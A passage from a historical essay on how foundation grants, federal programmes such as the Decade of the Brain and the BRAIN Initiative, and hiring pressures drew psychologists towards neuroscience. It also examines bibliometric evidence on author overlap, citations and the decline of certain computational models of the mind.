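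Two other parts of the programme bear more directly on absorption. Scientists with a doctorate in one field could get a year's funding to train in another. Psychologists could learn neuroscience this way and neuroscientists could learn psychology, so the offer fits a merger at least as well as an absorption. The Summer Institute in Cognitive Neuroscience, the summer school from the planning meeting, also received money every year. The James S. McDonnell Foundation granted $161,350 in 1989 for the next summer's course and $177,889 in 1991, but its grant was down to $100,000 by 1995. These sums are tiny, but a summer school brings in students before they have settled on a field, so I would guess that a dollar spent there did more to shape careers than a dollar spent on an established laboratory.

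The centre grants also followed particular people. When Gazzaniga moved from Dartmouth to the University of California, Davis, the James S. McDonnell Foundation paid $480,000 in 1993 for one more year of the centre he had started at Dartmouth.

### A decade without a budget

Neuroscientists were lobbying Washington long before brain scanners were common. In 1977 the Society for Neuroscience polled its members and found that 82% relied on the federal government for more than four-fifths of their research budgets. Its president, Floyd Bloom, asked members to write to Congress and explain how a cut would halt their work. The Society for Neuroscience's *Growth and Advocacy, Mid-1980s to Mid-1990s* records that Bloom and his colleague David Cohen testified that April. The House subcommittee then recommended a 15% increase for the neurological institute at NIH, compared with 12% for NIH as a whole.

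In 1987 the same committee of lobbyists helped draft a proposal for a multi-year brain research effort. The committee persuaded Representative Silvio Conte and Senator Donald Riegle to introduce legislation that, by the society's account, was meant to increase funding significantly. Dominick Purpura, another of the lobbyists, told Congress that recent budget cuts would leave American science behind that of other countries.

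The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-58* (1989), which President George H. W. Bush signed on 25 July 1989, provides no money. It names the ten years from January 1990 the "Decade of the Brain" and asks the president to issue a proclamation. Most of the text lists reasons for doing so. Congress put the cost of brain disorders at $305 billion a year, and praised PET and magnetic resonance imaging for letting researchers observe the living brain. The law lists psychology among the sciences that study the brain, but does not mention linguistics, philosophy or anthropology. It mentions computing as a way to handle neuroscientists' data and to simulate networks of neurons.

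Bush issued the proclamation almost a year later, on 17 July 1990. In *Decade of the Brain, 1990-1999* (White House, 1990), he called for "appropriate programs, ceremonies, and activities". Most of the hopes he listed were medical, such as better drugs for Alzheimer's disease and treatments for spinal injuries.

The lobbyists knew that the Decade of the Brain had not brought new money. Purpura went back to the Senate in 1990 and 1991 and asked how the president could support such an initiative while proposing cuts at NIH. The society used the title to court Congress, holding a yearly symposium for members and giving awards to helpful ones. Its historians write that significant increases "did not materialize until relatively late in the Decade", when Congress began to double the NIH budget. The doubling ran until the 2003 budget, so most of the extra money arrived after the decade was over.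 It also went to NIH as a whole, for cancer and heart disease as well as the brain.

At least some leaders of psychology took the resolution as an invitation to move the discipline towards research on the brain, though Congress had offered no money for this. In *The "Decade of the Brain"*, a column for members published soon after Bush signed the resolution, the president of the Association for Psychological Science asked whether psychology departments gave enough support to such research. The column also urged the association to recruit behavioural neuroscientists.

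### Health money and science money

In January 1993 the association's magazine printed another column, *The Brain in the Machine*, with spending figures for 1992. NIH spent over $110 million on psychology. NSF spent $22 million on all the behavioural and cognitive sciences, about 1% of its research budget, and less than $13 million of that was for language, cognition and social behaviour.

The ratio of five to one is rough because the two agencies' categories differ, and it may be too low. The column does not make clear whether the $110 million includes the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a large funder of psychology that did not join NIH until October 1992. Either way, a psychologist whose work had some connection with illness could apply to a much richer agency than one who only wanted to know how people think.

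The McDonnell-Pew programme's $12 million over three years came to $4 million a year, nearly a third of what NSF spent annually on language, cognition and social behaviour. By 1990, psychologists who wanted to study thinking, and whose work had no connection to a disease, could treat the two private foundations as a serious alternative to the government, provided they were willing to work with neuroscientists.

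According to the same column, about 90% of the research money in the Decade of the Brain went to the biology of the brain. The column gives no source for this figure, which may be too high because the column was complaining of prejudice against "soft" sciences. But the figure fits a 1982 survey by the Society for Neuroscience, in which only 16% of members mainly studied humans. That year some physiological psychologists, who study the bodily basis of behaviour, wrote an open letter to the society's council because they worried that behaviour was becoming secondary to work on cells and molecules. Five years later, after looking at their own collaborations, they were more optimistic. Most neuroscience money would not have gone to research on thinking, with or without brain scanners.

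NSF continued to fund work on computation and the mind. MIT News' *NSF Funds New Learning Center* reports that in 1992 NSF gave $3 million to MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences for a centre on how learning works in people and could work in computers. NSF's later large grants focused more on the brain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Observations* describes a $21.8 million award to Dartmouth in the mid-2000s for a centre under Gazzaniga on how education changes the brain. That was about as much as NSF spent on all the behavioural and cognitive sciences in 1992, though the award covered several years and inflation had cut the dollar's value by nearly a third.

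In 2013 NSF gave MIT $25 million over five years for a Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Campus Technology's *MIT Gets Bundle To Research Brains, Minds, and Machines* (2013) describes the center's purpose as studying how human intelligence emerges from brain activity. The plan joined models of intelligence with research on the brain, much as Miller had hoped to do in the 1970s.

### What the mental health institute wanted

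Psychologists who suspect that funders pushed them towards studying the brain are usually thinking of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Early in 2005 the Association for Psychological Science published an article, "Hitting the Bricks", about how the institute treated basic behavioural research. NIMH replied in *Behavioral Research at NIMH* that its budget was growing by at most 2% a year, less than inflation. It expected to fund about 559 new research grants that year, down from 630, and to cut the size of the new grants by 15 to 20% on average.

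With less money to give out, the institute had decided to judge applications by their relevance to its mission, their prospects of rapid progress and their novelty. It would give higher priority to basic behavioural research that "either is informed by or informs biology", or that aimed at solving mental health problems.

Suppose a psychologist in 2005 wants to test the four-rule model of addition by timing students as they carry. Her proposal has no biology and no patients. She could add a scanner and look for the brain regions that are busy when people hold a carried 1 in mind. Or she could test people with schizophrenia, who often have trouble holding things in mind, and see which rule they have trouble applying. Either change would improve her chances of being funded, but only adding the scanner would make her a cognitive neuroscientist.

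NIMH denied that it had made such changes compulsory. A basic grant did not need to name a disorder, include patients or measure both brain and behaviour. Seven of the eleven researchers its critics had named held NIMH grants at the time. The institute's examples of work it liked included Marcel Just's use of functional MRI to study how people understand language, but also Jennifer Crocker's research on self-worth, whose description mentions no brain measurements. The denial is believable, but a preference still matters a good deal when there are fewer grants, because a reviewer who has to turn down good proposals will use whatever reasons the institute supplies.

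Around 2010 NIMH went further with its Research Domain Criteria, a framework for studying mental disorders without relying on the standard diagnoses. The framework is a grid whose rows are mental functions. One group of rows, "cognitive systems", covers subjects that cognitive psychologists study, including attention, perception, working memory and language. The columns are ways to study each function, including five biological ones (genes, molecules, cells, circuits and physiology) as well as behaviour and self-report.

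A psychologist might see the grid as the brain sciences taking over the measurement of memory and attention. But they could also see it as a sign of psychology's influence, because psychologists had drawn the distinctions between those functions, and geneticists were now organising their work around those distinctions.

### From four billion to ten

In 2013, NIH launched the federal government's next named brain programme, the BRAIN Initiative, to develop new tools for recording and changing the activity of brain cells. Unlike the Decade of the Brain, it had a budget, which rose from $100 million a year at launch to about $680 million in 2023, then fell to $321 million in 2025, according to *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025), an analysis for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

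Mesa also added up all the NIH grants that the agency classes as neuroscience. The total rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, an increase of 150%, or about 70% after inflation. Neuroscience's share of all the money that NIH awarded to outside researchers rose from 17.3% to 28.4%.

The percentages allow a further calculation. If $4.2 billion was 17.3% of the total in 2008, NIH awarded about $24 billion in all, or $35 billion in 2024 dollars. In 2024 it awarded about $37 billion. The whole budget for outside researchers had barely grown in real terms, so neuroscience grew mostly by taking a larger share, and what was left for everything else shrank by about a tenth. (Consumer prices are only an approximate guide to the cost of research, so the tenth is approximate too.)

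Mesa attributes the growth largely to a shift towards big projects, including the BRAIN Initiative. But the initiative's budget peaked at about a ninth of the $6.3 billion increase. The aging of the US population, another cause she reports, looks more important. The National Institute on Aging increased its funding for medical schools by 178% between 2011 and 2020.

Little of this money was for cognitive neuroscience. Medical schools received more of the total than schools of arts and sciences, where most psychology departments are. A grant to study the proteins in Alzheimer's disease and a grant to scan people reading verbs would presumably both count as neuroscience, and the totals do not separate them.

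The table lists the available funding figures. They measure different things, and the Sloan programme is missing because Miller gives no total.

| Money | When | Dollars of the time | 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell gift for Washington University's centre on higher brain function | 1980 | $5.5 million | $21 million |
| McDonnell-Pew programme, average year | First three years | $4 million | $10 million |
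| NSF, language, cognition and social behaviour | 1992 | Under $13 million | Under $29 million |
| NSF, all behavioural and cognitive sciences | 1992 | $22 million | $49 million |
| NIH, psychology | 1992 | Over $110 million | Over $246 million |
| BRAIN Initiative | 2013 | $100 million | $135 million |
| BRAIN Initiative | 2023 | $680 million | $700 million |
| BRAIN Initiative | 2025 | $321 million | $310 million |
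| NIH, neuroscience | 2008 | $4.2 billion | $6.1 billion |
| NIH, neuroscience | 2024 | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion |

The growth has since stopped in at least some places. Mesa wrote in November 2025 that funding cuts had led neuroscience departments to reduce hiring and support for trainees. If federal money drew psychologists into studying the brain, a long fall in that money ought to send some of them back, or at least reduce the number who make the move. It is too early to tell whether this is happening.

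### Did the money come first?

Neuroscience was already growing fast before the government declared a Decade of the Brain, so the declaration and any money it brought cannot explain most of psychologists' move into the field. The Society for Neuroscience grew from 6,351 members in 1979 to 13,433 in 1989, and the number of neuroscience departments and programmes rose from 29 in 1978 to 47 in 1986, while federal research budgets were growing more slowly than before. Petersen and his colleagues published their PET study of single words in 1988, a year before the Decade of the Brain resolution and the first McDonnell-Pew centres.

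Functional MRI also arrived before the large-scale funding. The groups that first detected the BOLD signal in people in 1991 worked at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Minnesota, and neither institution was among the eight that won centre grants. fMRI was already overtaking PET when the NIH budget began to double in the late 1990s, so the doubling could not have started the shift. It may well have made the shift much larger, because it came just when hundreds of laboratories wanted scanner time and could show reviewers results from other people's scans.

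NIMH's 2005 priorities and the BRAIN Initiative came even later. They could have kept psychologists in brain research, but they cannot explain why anyone entered the field in the early 1990s.

The private money is a better candidate, since it came early and went to the right people. McDonnell's gift to Washington University came eight years before the single-word study there, and planning for McDonnell-Pew began in 1986. But the foundation asked Gazzaniga, Posner and Raichle what to fund, and they were already doing that work. Rubin describes the foundation as looking for places where its money would have the greatest impact, and a sensible donor with that aim picks a field that is about to grow.

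Researchers evaluating the BRAIN Initiative have run into the same difficulty. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* compared the citations of work the initiative funded with the typical figure for the field. A reviewer objected that any project good enough to win a grant would probably have been cited more than average anyway, so the researchers added a comparison with ordinary NIH grants, which had also passed review.

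Somebody could do something similar for McDonnell-Pew. Eight institutions won centres in 1989, while Brown, Harvard, Iowa, Pittsburgh and Yale competed but apparently didn't win one. If the winners hired many more cognitive neuroscientists over the next ten years than those five did, the money probably mattered. If Harvard and Pittsburgh kept pace without it, the foundations mostly backed something that was going to happen anyway.

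Psychologists also had a financial reason to move before any of these programmes began. The 1993 column estimates that federal funding for behavioural science shrank by about 25% during the 1970s and 1980s, while funding for other disciplines grew by an average of 30%.

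## Did psychologists move into neuroscience?

By 1990, a new instrument, new money and falling budgets in psychology were pushing psychologists towards brain research. The fullest attempt to count how many moved is Petrovich and Viola's *The “cognitive neuroscience revolution” is not a (Kuhnian) revolution* (2022). It used forty years of author and citation counts to test whether brain research had displaced cognitive psychology in the way a new school of scientists displaces an old one. The paper concluded that it had not.

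### Counting authors

To count authors, Petrovich and Viola used Dimensions, a database that gives each researcher an identifying number and uses a machine-learning program to sort papers by field. Between 1980 and December 2021, it recorded about 2.4 million papers in psychology, 2.4 million in neuroscience and 0.7 million in cognitive science. They compared how many people had published in each field, and how many had published in more than one, in 1980 and in 2020.

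| At least one paper in | Authors in 1980 | Authors in 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 11,478 | 79,061 | 589% |
| Neuroscience | 42,281 | 408,513 | 866% |
| Psychology | 28,293 | 397,879 | 1,306% |
| Cognitive science and neuroscience | 3,136 | 25,110 | 701% |
| Cognitive science and psychology | 8,293 | 48,095 | 480% |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 3,648 | 65,956 | 1,708% |
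| All three | 2,244 | 16,288 | 626% |

The last four increases are each 100 percentage points lower than those Petrovich and Viola reported, because they gave the 2020 count as a percentage of the 1980 count. For example, they listed a group that grew to about eight times its size as +801%, when the increase was 701%. The counts are unaffected.

The share of people publishing in psychology who also published in neuroscience rose from 13% in 1980 to 17% in 2020. In cognitive science, it rose from 27% to 32%. These are small increases for a period that included PET, functional MRI and the doubling of the NIH budget. Psychology as a whole is a poor guide because it includes clinical, educational and social psychologists, most of whom don't need brain scanners. But even in cognitive science, two-thirds of authors in 2020 had no neuroscience paper, and their number had grown from 8,342 in 1980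 to 53,951.

All three fields grew, but cognitive science grew more slowly than psychology or neuroscience. Its authors made up about 17% of everyone who published in any of the three fields in 1980 and about 10% in 2020. The field's ties also shifted slightly towards neuroscience. The share of cognitive science authors who also published in psychology fell from 72% to 61%, while the share who also published in neuroscience rose, though psychology remained by far the more common second field.

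The share of neuroscience authors who also published in psychology nearly doubled, from 8.6% to 16.1%, a larger rise than in the share of psychology authors who also published in neuroscience. Both shares describe the same 65,956 people, and the first rose faster only because the number of neuroscience authors grew less than the number of psychology authors. The difference therefore doesn't show that neuroscientists were moving towards psychology faster than psychologists were moving towards neuroscience. The counts can't be used to tell which field anyone started in.

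Counts of people who published in both fields also don't measure how many left psychology. A psychologist who designs the task for a colleague's scanning study, a neuroscientist who adds a memory test to a study of ageing, and a former psychologist in a neurology department who still publishes the occasional behavioural experiment would all be counted, but only the last has moved. Measuring departures would require following the same people over time and counting how many who published only psychology in 1985 published only neuroscience in 1995. Even that would miss students who might once have become cognitive psychologists but trained as neuroscientists from the start. They never appear among psychology's authors, and they could well be the largest group.

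Some of the overlap may have causes other than changing interests. If researchers are now listed as authors on more papers a year than in 1980, more researchers will have papers in two fields by chance. Petrovich and Viola also warn that the database sometimes merges people who share a common name, though they think these errors are small relative to the totals. "Cognitive science" here is a category from an Australian and New Zealand research classification, which lists it next to psychology. Most papers in AI and linguistics are presumably classified elsewhere, so the category is narrower than the six disciplines Miller had in mind.

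### Who cites whom

A psychologist can also move into neuroscience without changing journals, by reading and citing different work. Petrovich and Viola analyzed citations using Web of Science, which sorts whole journals instead of single papers. It lists 1,028 journals in psychology and 473 in neuroscience, with 50 in both groups.

In journals of experimental psychology, the branch that includes most laboratory work on thinking, 17.2% of citations go to neuroscience journals, compared with about 2% in applied psychology. Neuroscience journals send only 2.13% of their citations to experimental psychology and almost none to most other kinds of psychology. Nearly half of their citations go to other neuroscience journals, 13% to clinical neurology and 9% to biochemistry and molecular biology.

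Much of this large difference is due to the sizes of the two fields. The neuroscience journals in the dataset contain about 44 million references and the experimental psychology journals about 5.8 million. Applying the two shares to these totals gives about 940,000 citations from neuroscience to experimental psychology and about a million the other way. This estimate is rough because some journals belong to both groups, but it suggests that the two fields cite each other about equally often. These citations matter more to experimental psychology, where they make up about a sixth of all references, than to neuroscience, where they make up about a fiftieth.

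Neuroscience and psychology have cited each other more and more over forty years. The share of neuroscience's citations that go to psychology has risen, and Petrovich and Viola report that the share going to experimental psychology tripled. The share of experimental psychology's citations that go to neuroscience nearly doubled. This fits a merger better than a takeover, though neuroscience cited psychology very little at the start.

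However, most of the 50 journals that belong to both cognitive psychology and neuroscience fell into the neuroscience cluster on their map, which places journals close together when they cite the same sources. Journals that serve both fields therefore seem to rely mainly on the neuroscience literature, although cognitive psychology has not disappeared, since its journals still form their own cluster beside neuroscience.

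### The neuroscience that went missing

An earlier and better-known count had found almost no movement into neuroscience. In *An empirical analysis of trends in psychology*, Robins, Gosling and Craik (1999) compared the prominence of four schools: psychoanalysis, behaviourism, cognitive psychology and neuroscience. They searched for keywords in doctoral dissertations and in four general psychology journals, including *American Psychologist* and *Psychological Review*. They also counted how often the four journals cited each school's own leading journals. Cognitive psychology overtook behaviourism in the 1970s on all three measures, while neuroscience barely rose on any of them.

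They had not expected this. *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (*American Scientist*, 1998), their account of the same work for general readers, describes a second search with extra terms ("brain", "MRI", "PET") and a count of citations to any journal with "neuro" or "brain" in its title. They still found at most a minor upward trend. One explanation they offered was that their measures might take another decade to register the change. Another was that neuroscience was growing outside psychology. Articles in *Science*, for instance, had cited neuroscience journals much more often since the late 1980s, but rarely cited journals from the other three schools.

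Delay is a good part of the answer for functional MRI, because the count stops in 1995, before most of the papers existed. A search of PubMed, the medical literature database, finds 9 papers on functional MRI of the brain for 1993 and 2,139 for 2007. But the count does cover the PET years, and psychology's general journals took little notice of PET research.

*Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties*, Spear's 2007 paper, disputed the finding on other grounds. Robins and his colleagues had asked neuroscientists in psychology departments which journals to track, and the four neuroscience journals chosen deal very little with human beings. Their main keyword search covered only words beginning "neurosci" or "neuropsy", so it missed every other "neuro-" term. Spear also objected to using four psychology journals to represent the whole discipline. He compared them to a stage on which the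 discipline presents itself, where a popular story such as the cognitive revolution would be expected to do well. Even in 1995, cognitive psychology's best year on the citation measure, only 344 (2.1%) of the 16,727 items cited in the four psychology journals came from the leading cognitive journals.

Spear searched all the journal articles in PsycINFO, psychology's main index, for words beginning with "neuro", excluding "neurosis" and related words. By this measure, attention to neuroscience grew in much the same pattern as attention to cognitive psychology. The search may be too broad, because PsycINFO includes whatever its compilers judge relevant to psychologists, and a change in their judgement would look like a change in psychology. But the two results are compatible, since neuroscience could have spread through specialist journals while the general ones changed little.

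The four schools are also hard to separate. Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn* that labels such as "cognitivism" and "behaviourism" are too vague to divide psychologists into distinct groups. A brain-imaging study of memory is even harder to classify, because it is both cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Any method that counts a paper less towards one field because it also belongs to the other will misdescribe the people who do both.

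In *The Neuroscientification of Psychology*, Haslam, Vylomova and colleagues (2022) searched the abstracts of 798,402 psychology articles published between 1965 and 2016 for 522 terms that belong only to neuroscience, without dividing psychology into schools. The share of abstracts with at least one such term rose from 9.15% to 16.45%. For the 199 terms containing "neur-", it rose from 2.30% to 10.06%.

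The share of abstracts that mention the brain without using a "neur-" word, found by subtracting one series from the other, fell from 6.85% to 6.39%. All of the growth was therefore in abstracts with a "neur-" word. Part of this could be a change of vocabulary, with psychologists calling "neural" what they would once have described some other way, but that cannot explain all of it, because the total rose too.

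*The Neuroscientification of Psychology* reports that the use of neuroscience terms in psychology abstracts rose at a steady rate from the mid-1970s, with no jump when scanners arrived or when budgets doubled. Imaging seems to have kept an existing trend going, and it may have changed who took part. The steepest rises were in social and clinical psychology journals, which had started low, while experimental and cognitive psychology stayed in the middle throughout. By 2016, five abstracts in six still contained none of the study's 522 terms.

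Leading departments had moved further into neuroscience than the average article suggests. Spear looked at where members of five top-ranked American psychology departments (Stanford, Michigan, Yale, UCLA and Illinois) published between 1996 and 2005. A social psychology journal came first with 194 papers, and the *Journal of Neuroscience* came second with 125. The *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* had 75 and *NeuroImage* had 66. No journal devoted purely to cognitive psychology made the top ten.

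Some of those papers must have come from behavioural neuroscientists, many of whom study animals and who had belonged to psychology departments long before brain scanners were available. Still, a student who joined one of these departments in 2005 to study thinking would have found neuroscience hard to avoid. About 17% of the professors also belonged to a neuroscience programme and 20% to a cognitive science programme, with 6% in both, and 10% took part in a hybrid of the two.

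### How a psychologist gets drawn over

Training is the earliest point at which a small push can set the direction of an academic career for decades. Elizabeth Phelps trained in cognitive psychology at what she calls the end of the cognitive revolution and the beginning of the neuroscience one. In *Looking Beyond the ‘Neuro’ Revolution in Psychological Science*, a column she wrote as president of the Association for Psychological Science, she recalls attending the first Summer Institute in Cognitive Neuroscience. She also won one of the first McDonnell fellowships meant to teach neuroscience techniques to cognitive psychologists. Her mentors included William Hirst, who had wondered aloud whether pictures of the brain would teach anybody anything.

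Phelps remembers a time when just linking an interesting behaviour to brain activity seemed like news. That would attract a young researcher, who could publish by repeating a known experiment in a scanner. She thinks the excitement has since worn off and neuroscience has become an ordinary part of psychology. She may be right, but she took the retraining and went on to lead the association, so her experience isn't typical.

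The University of Oregon's *We're Hiring* (2017) advertised three assistant professorships in its psychology department, one each in cognitive neuroscience, developmental cognitive neuroscience, and social and personality psychology. A cognitive psychologist who timed people's answers and never recorded from the brain would have been a poor fit for all three. Oregon was Posner's university and had won one of the McDonnell-Pew centres, so its department probably favours neuroscience more than most. A proper count would record how many advertisements asked for brain methods, across many departments and years.

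A new professor in the United States usually receives start-up money, a one-off sum from the university for equipment and staff. Researchers who use brain imaging need enough of it to pay for their first studies, which provide the pilot results for their first grant application. Universities seldom publish these sums, so it is hard to say how much they favour these researchers. A university that provides a large sum also expects to recover the money through grants.

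Grants matter most at tenure, when the university decides whether to make a post permanent. In *Righting the Ship*, Lilienfeld (2017) claims that in a growing number of psychology departments nobody can be hired, tenured or promoted without a solid record of winning grants, whatever the quality of their research. He recalls a psychiatry department whose chairman opened the weekly talks by announcing who had won federal grants and for exactly how much, but never mentioned a discovery. He gives no figure for how many departments work this way.

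Because scanning is expensive, this rule would push psychologists towards studying the brain even if no one on the tenure committee cared about the brain. A psychologist who needs only a timer can do good work without a grant, but not having one counts against her in a department that judges people by their grants. Lilienfeld quotes the line attributed to the bank robber Willie Sutton, that he robbed banks because that was where the money was.

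Psychologists also received funding for brain research. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *NINDS and Psychologists Share in Promise of Neuroscience*, 158 psychologists led grants from NIH's neurology institute in the 1995 financial year. The institute funded about 31% of applications for regular grants, a higher rate than at most NIH institutes.

Psychologists who move into neuroscience tend to stay. Lilienfeld thinks the need for continuous funding keeps researchers on the same line of work for years, because an application needs promising early results and a renewal needs a run of positive ones. He accepts that neuroscience requires money but objects to treating money as the measure of merit. He notes that Paul Meehl, whom he calls the most influential clinical psychologist of the later twentieth century, received one federal grant in his career.

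Departments have also changed their names. Jonathan Baron (2018), a psychologist and journal editor, writes in *Forms of explanation and why they may matter* that psychology departments are "often now renamed to reflect the new emphasis", and he lists hiring there among the things that alarm people. "Often" is imprecise, but the renamed departments could be counted using old university catalogues. It would be useful to compare that count with job advertisements, because a department might change its name to suit people it had already hired or to attract others. Some of the new names, such as Dartmouth's Psychological and Brain Sciences, add the brain but keep psychology.

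All this describes the United States best. One reader of Phelps's column commented that nine of the top ten psychology departments in the United Kingdom had a brain imaging centre, or access to one, before 2008, and that imaging was still the exception in German psychology. Another reader had complained that many German professors thought psychologists could learn nothing from the brain. A former reviewer for the German Research Foundation called that complaint annoying and said he had seen plenty of funded work on neural networks. Readers' comments are weak evidence, but if the difference is real, German psychology would be a good place to study what happens without the push toward neuroscience.

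### The argument over hiring

In 2016 four psychologists, Seth Schwartz, Scott Lilienfeld, Alan Meca and Katheryn Sauvigné, argued in *American Psychologist* that neuroscience was increasingly shaping what psychology departments studied, whom they hired and what they taught. They called for "inclusiveness over exclusiveness". Their article also included survey data, and Lilienfeld later cited it for the finding that many researchers felt pressure to put brain imaging or other biological methods into their grant proposals. The survey measured only perceived pressure, and psychologists who resented it may have been more likely to respond, but this is some of the only direct evidence available.

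Schwartz and his colleagues had argued that psychology needs several levels of analysis, with some questions best studied in the brain and others in behaviour or experience. Two psychologists published replies. Tryon (2016), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, called the argument obsolete because neural network models already join psychology to neuroscience, and drew out consequences for training. Arthur Staats took a position closer to Schwartz's, and warned that many attempts to explain psychology by the brain rest on bad logic, such as treating a correlation as a cause.

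Schwartz, Lilienfeld and colleagues replied to both in *Psychology and Neuroscience*. Against Tryon, they argued that showing a model could account for something isn't evidence that it does. They gave examples of questions for which the brain seems the wrong place to start, such as how immigrants adjust to a new country or how family members interpret one another's remarks. They wanted neuroscience "to supplement, rather than to supplant" the rest of psychology.

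Schwartz and his colleagues have the better case about what departments should do, since nobody has a neural network model of how immigrants settle in. But their examples come mostly from social and cultural psychology. Studying the brain has the most to offer research on memory, attention and language, so a department that hires a brain imager to work on those subjects is much less obviously making a mistake. The exchange also leaves open how often imagers replaced other psychologists, such as retiring memory researchers, and how often departments added imagers while keeping their other posts.

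### Uta and Chris Frith

Uta Frith, who is known for her work on autism, and her husband Chris Frith moved from psychology into neuroscience together. According to BrainFacts (2020), Uta first studied experimental psychology in Germany. She moved to London after graduating from Saarbrücken and met Chris there in 1965. In a profile for The Transmitter, she says the psychologist Hans Eysenck had been a hero of hers because his books debunked psychoanalysis. In the same profile, the neuroscientist Karl Friston says people generally regard the couple as the matriarch and patriarch of cognitive neuroscience.

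Their own account, *Scenes from a Marriage* (2026), is subtitled "How We Found Our Way from Experimental Psychology to Social Neuroscience". They attribute the changes in their thinking to information processing, computers and brain imaging, which "together … ousted behaviorism" from its dominant place in experimental psychology. In their version, imaging was a late addition to the cognitive revolution against behaviourism, and it did not displace cognitive psychology.

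In *The Biological Basis of Social Interaction*, Uta Frith and Chris Frith (2001) say that disorders led them to the view that every level of mental processing affects how people deal with one another. They reasoned that if brain disorders can damage social life in different ways, social ability must have several components with foundations in the brain. Psychologists had drawn the same inference about reading from patients who could read "yacht" but not "yatched". The Friths extended it to social life, where it was then checked with brain images. By then Uta worked at both the Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience and the psychology department of University College London, and Chris worked at a department of cognitive neurology.

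Neither Uta nor Chris Frith gave up psychology. Uta made the case for cognitive explanations of autism in the 38th Sir Frederick Bartlett Lecture, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology* in 2012. Chris retired from the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging in 2007 and, according to his website, went on to study how people share their picture of the world, partly through new ways of testing people in groups. In a count of authors like Petrovich and Viola's, each of them would be part of the overlap in any year he or she published in both fields.

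Their memories come from two people for whom the change went very well. A psychologist who failed to get tenure in 2005 because she had no scanner and no grant might describe the same years differently, and she is less likely to be invited to write about them. John Bruer, whose foundation had paid for much of the early training, tried to avoid selecting only people who had succeeded. For *Can We Talk* (Bruer, 2009), he chose 28 researchers who were already very active in the study of attention in the mid-1980s and followed them forward to 2005, linking two researchers when later papers cited both of them. The starting groups were cognitive psychologists, people who recorded from single nerve cells, people who studied brain-damaged patients and people who recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The last three groups were working on the brain before functional MRI existed. In attention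 research, at least, cognitive neuroscience did not consist only of psychologists who had switched.

### One textbook, twenty-five years apart

John Anderson, who developed the ACT-R production system, published the first edition of his textbook *Cognitive Psychology and Its Implications* in 1980. It contained few references to neuroscience and said little about how facts about the brain might affect theories of the mind. The 2005 edition has a version of Brodmann's map, a numbered chart of the areas of the cortex, inside its cover, and nearly every chapter discusses evidence from the brain at some length.

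Both editions have the same author, so the change didn't come from a neuroscientist taking over the book. A successful textbook has to suit the teachers who assign it, so it is a fair guide to what ordinary courses cover, and probably a better one than the journals. Between 1980 and 2005, brain evidence became part of what undergraduates had to learn in cognitive psychology. The chapters still cover perception, memory, language and problem-solving, with findings about the brain used as evidence.

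Neuroscientists' reading also changed. *Principles of Neural Science*, the standard textbook by Eric Kandel, James Schwartz and Thomas Jessell, drew increasingly on psychological models in its editions up to 2000. Medical students who used it were learning some cognitive psychology, though it often wasn't called that.

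## What happened to computational models of the mind?

John Anderson brought the brain into his textbook while he kept developing ACT-R, his computational model of the mind. Critics say many other psychologists abandoned computational models when they began studying the brain, and replaced theories of how people think with maps of where in the brain they do it.

### What shrank and what grew

Counting the papers with a working model in psychology and imaging journals each year would test the complaint directly. The counts below are a less direct test because they cover cognitive science's own journal and conference.

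Gentner (2010), in *Psychology in Cognitive Science*, looked at who wrote the first two issues of the journal *Cognitive Science* in each decade. Psychologists made up about a quarter of the authors in 1978 and over half in 2008, so psychology, not neuroscience, came to dominate the journal. Gentner also complains that some psychologists think a theory isn't worth publishing until somebody has tested it on people. That standard excludes papers that only present a model, and it has nothing to do with brain imaging.

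According to Gentner, the area that shrank most was knowledge representation, which means writing out explicitly what people know. Pat Hayes, for instance, wrote more than 80 statements about how liquids behave, such as that unsupported water spreads out on a flat surface. Four of the six main talks at the 1979 conference were largely about knowledge representation, but by 2010 Gentner thought it had "dwindled sharply". Her chart of the decline mixes counts of conference papers with her own estimates of how much attention each topic got. She also had a stake in the matter, because she works on analogy, one of the areas where explicit symbols have done best.

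But its first big challenger was another kind of model. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. They took off in 1986, two years before Petersen and his colleagues published their PET study of single words. James McClelland, a leader of that movement, also thinks the field has changed direction since 1979, away from treating the mind as a machine for processing symbols and towards treating thought as something that emerges from simpler processes (McClelland, 2010). He and Gentner disagree about how much the field lost, but in both accounts one style of modelling gave way to others.

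*Topics and Trends in Cognitive Science (2000-2017)* (Rothe, Rich and Li, 2018) has the best count for later years. It used software to sort 6,920 papers from the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference into 20 topics. Probabilistic modelling, which treats thinking as weighing evidence by the rules of probability, more than doubled its share of the papers and became the most popular topic. The share for mathematical psychology also rose, while the share for neural networks fell from an early peak and had begun to recover by 2017.

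Neural networks came back as a topic with a different focus. Until 2005 the most typical papers on the topic were about connectionist models of mental processes, but from 2012 they were mostly about neurons and brain circuits. The words "connectionist" and "node" became less common, while "brain", "neuron", "layer" and "vector" became more common. The last two may come from machine learning.

Modelling at this conference grew during the years when fMRI spread through psychology. But the count has an obvious weakness, which is that it misses psychologists who left for imaging conferences.

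Counting models of the mind is harder within neuroscience, because only some of the work called "computational" there offers a theory of thinking. The neuroscience papers in *PLoS Computational Biology* include models of behaviour and cognition, but also detailed models of single cells and methods for analysing images, according to *A brief overview of 20 years of neuroscience in PLoS Computational Biology* (Berry, Graham and Blackwell, 2026).

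### Scanners without models

The complaint is more convincing when applied to the imagers. *A Bayesian framework for simultaneously modeling neural and behavioral data* (Turner, Forstmann and colleagues, 2013) describes two separate lines of research. Modellers relied on behaviour alone to support their theories, while imagers used statistical models that link brain activity to experimental conditions. The *t* test that compares finding verbs with reading nouns is one such model, and it requires no theory of how people find verbs.

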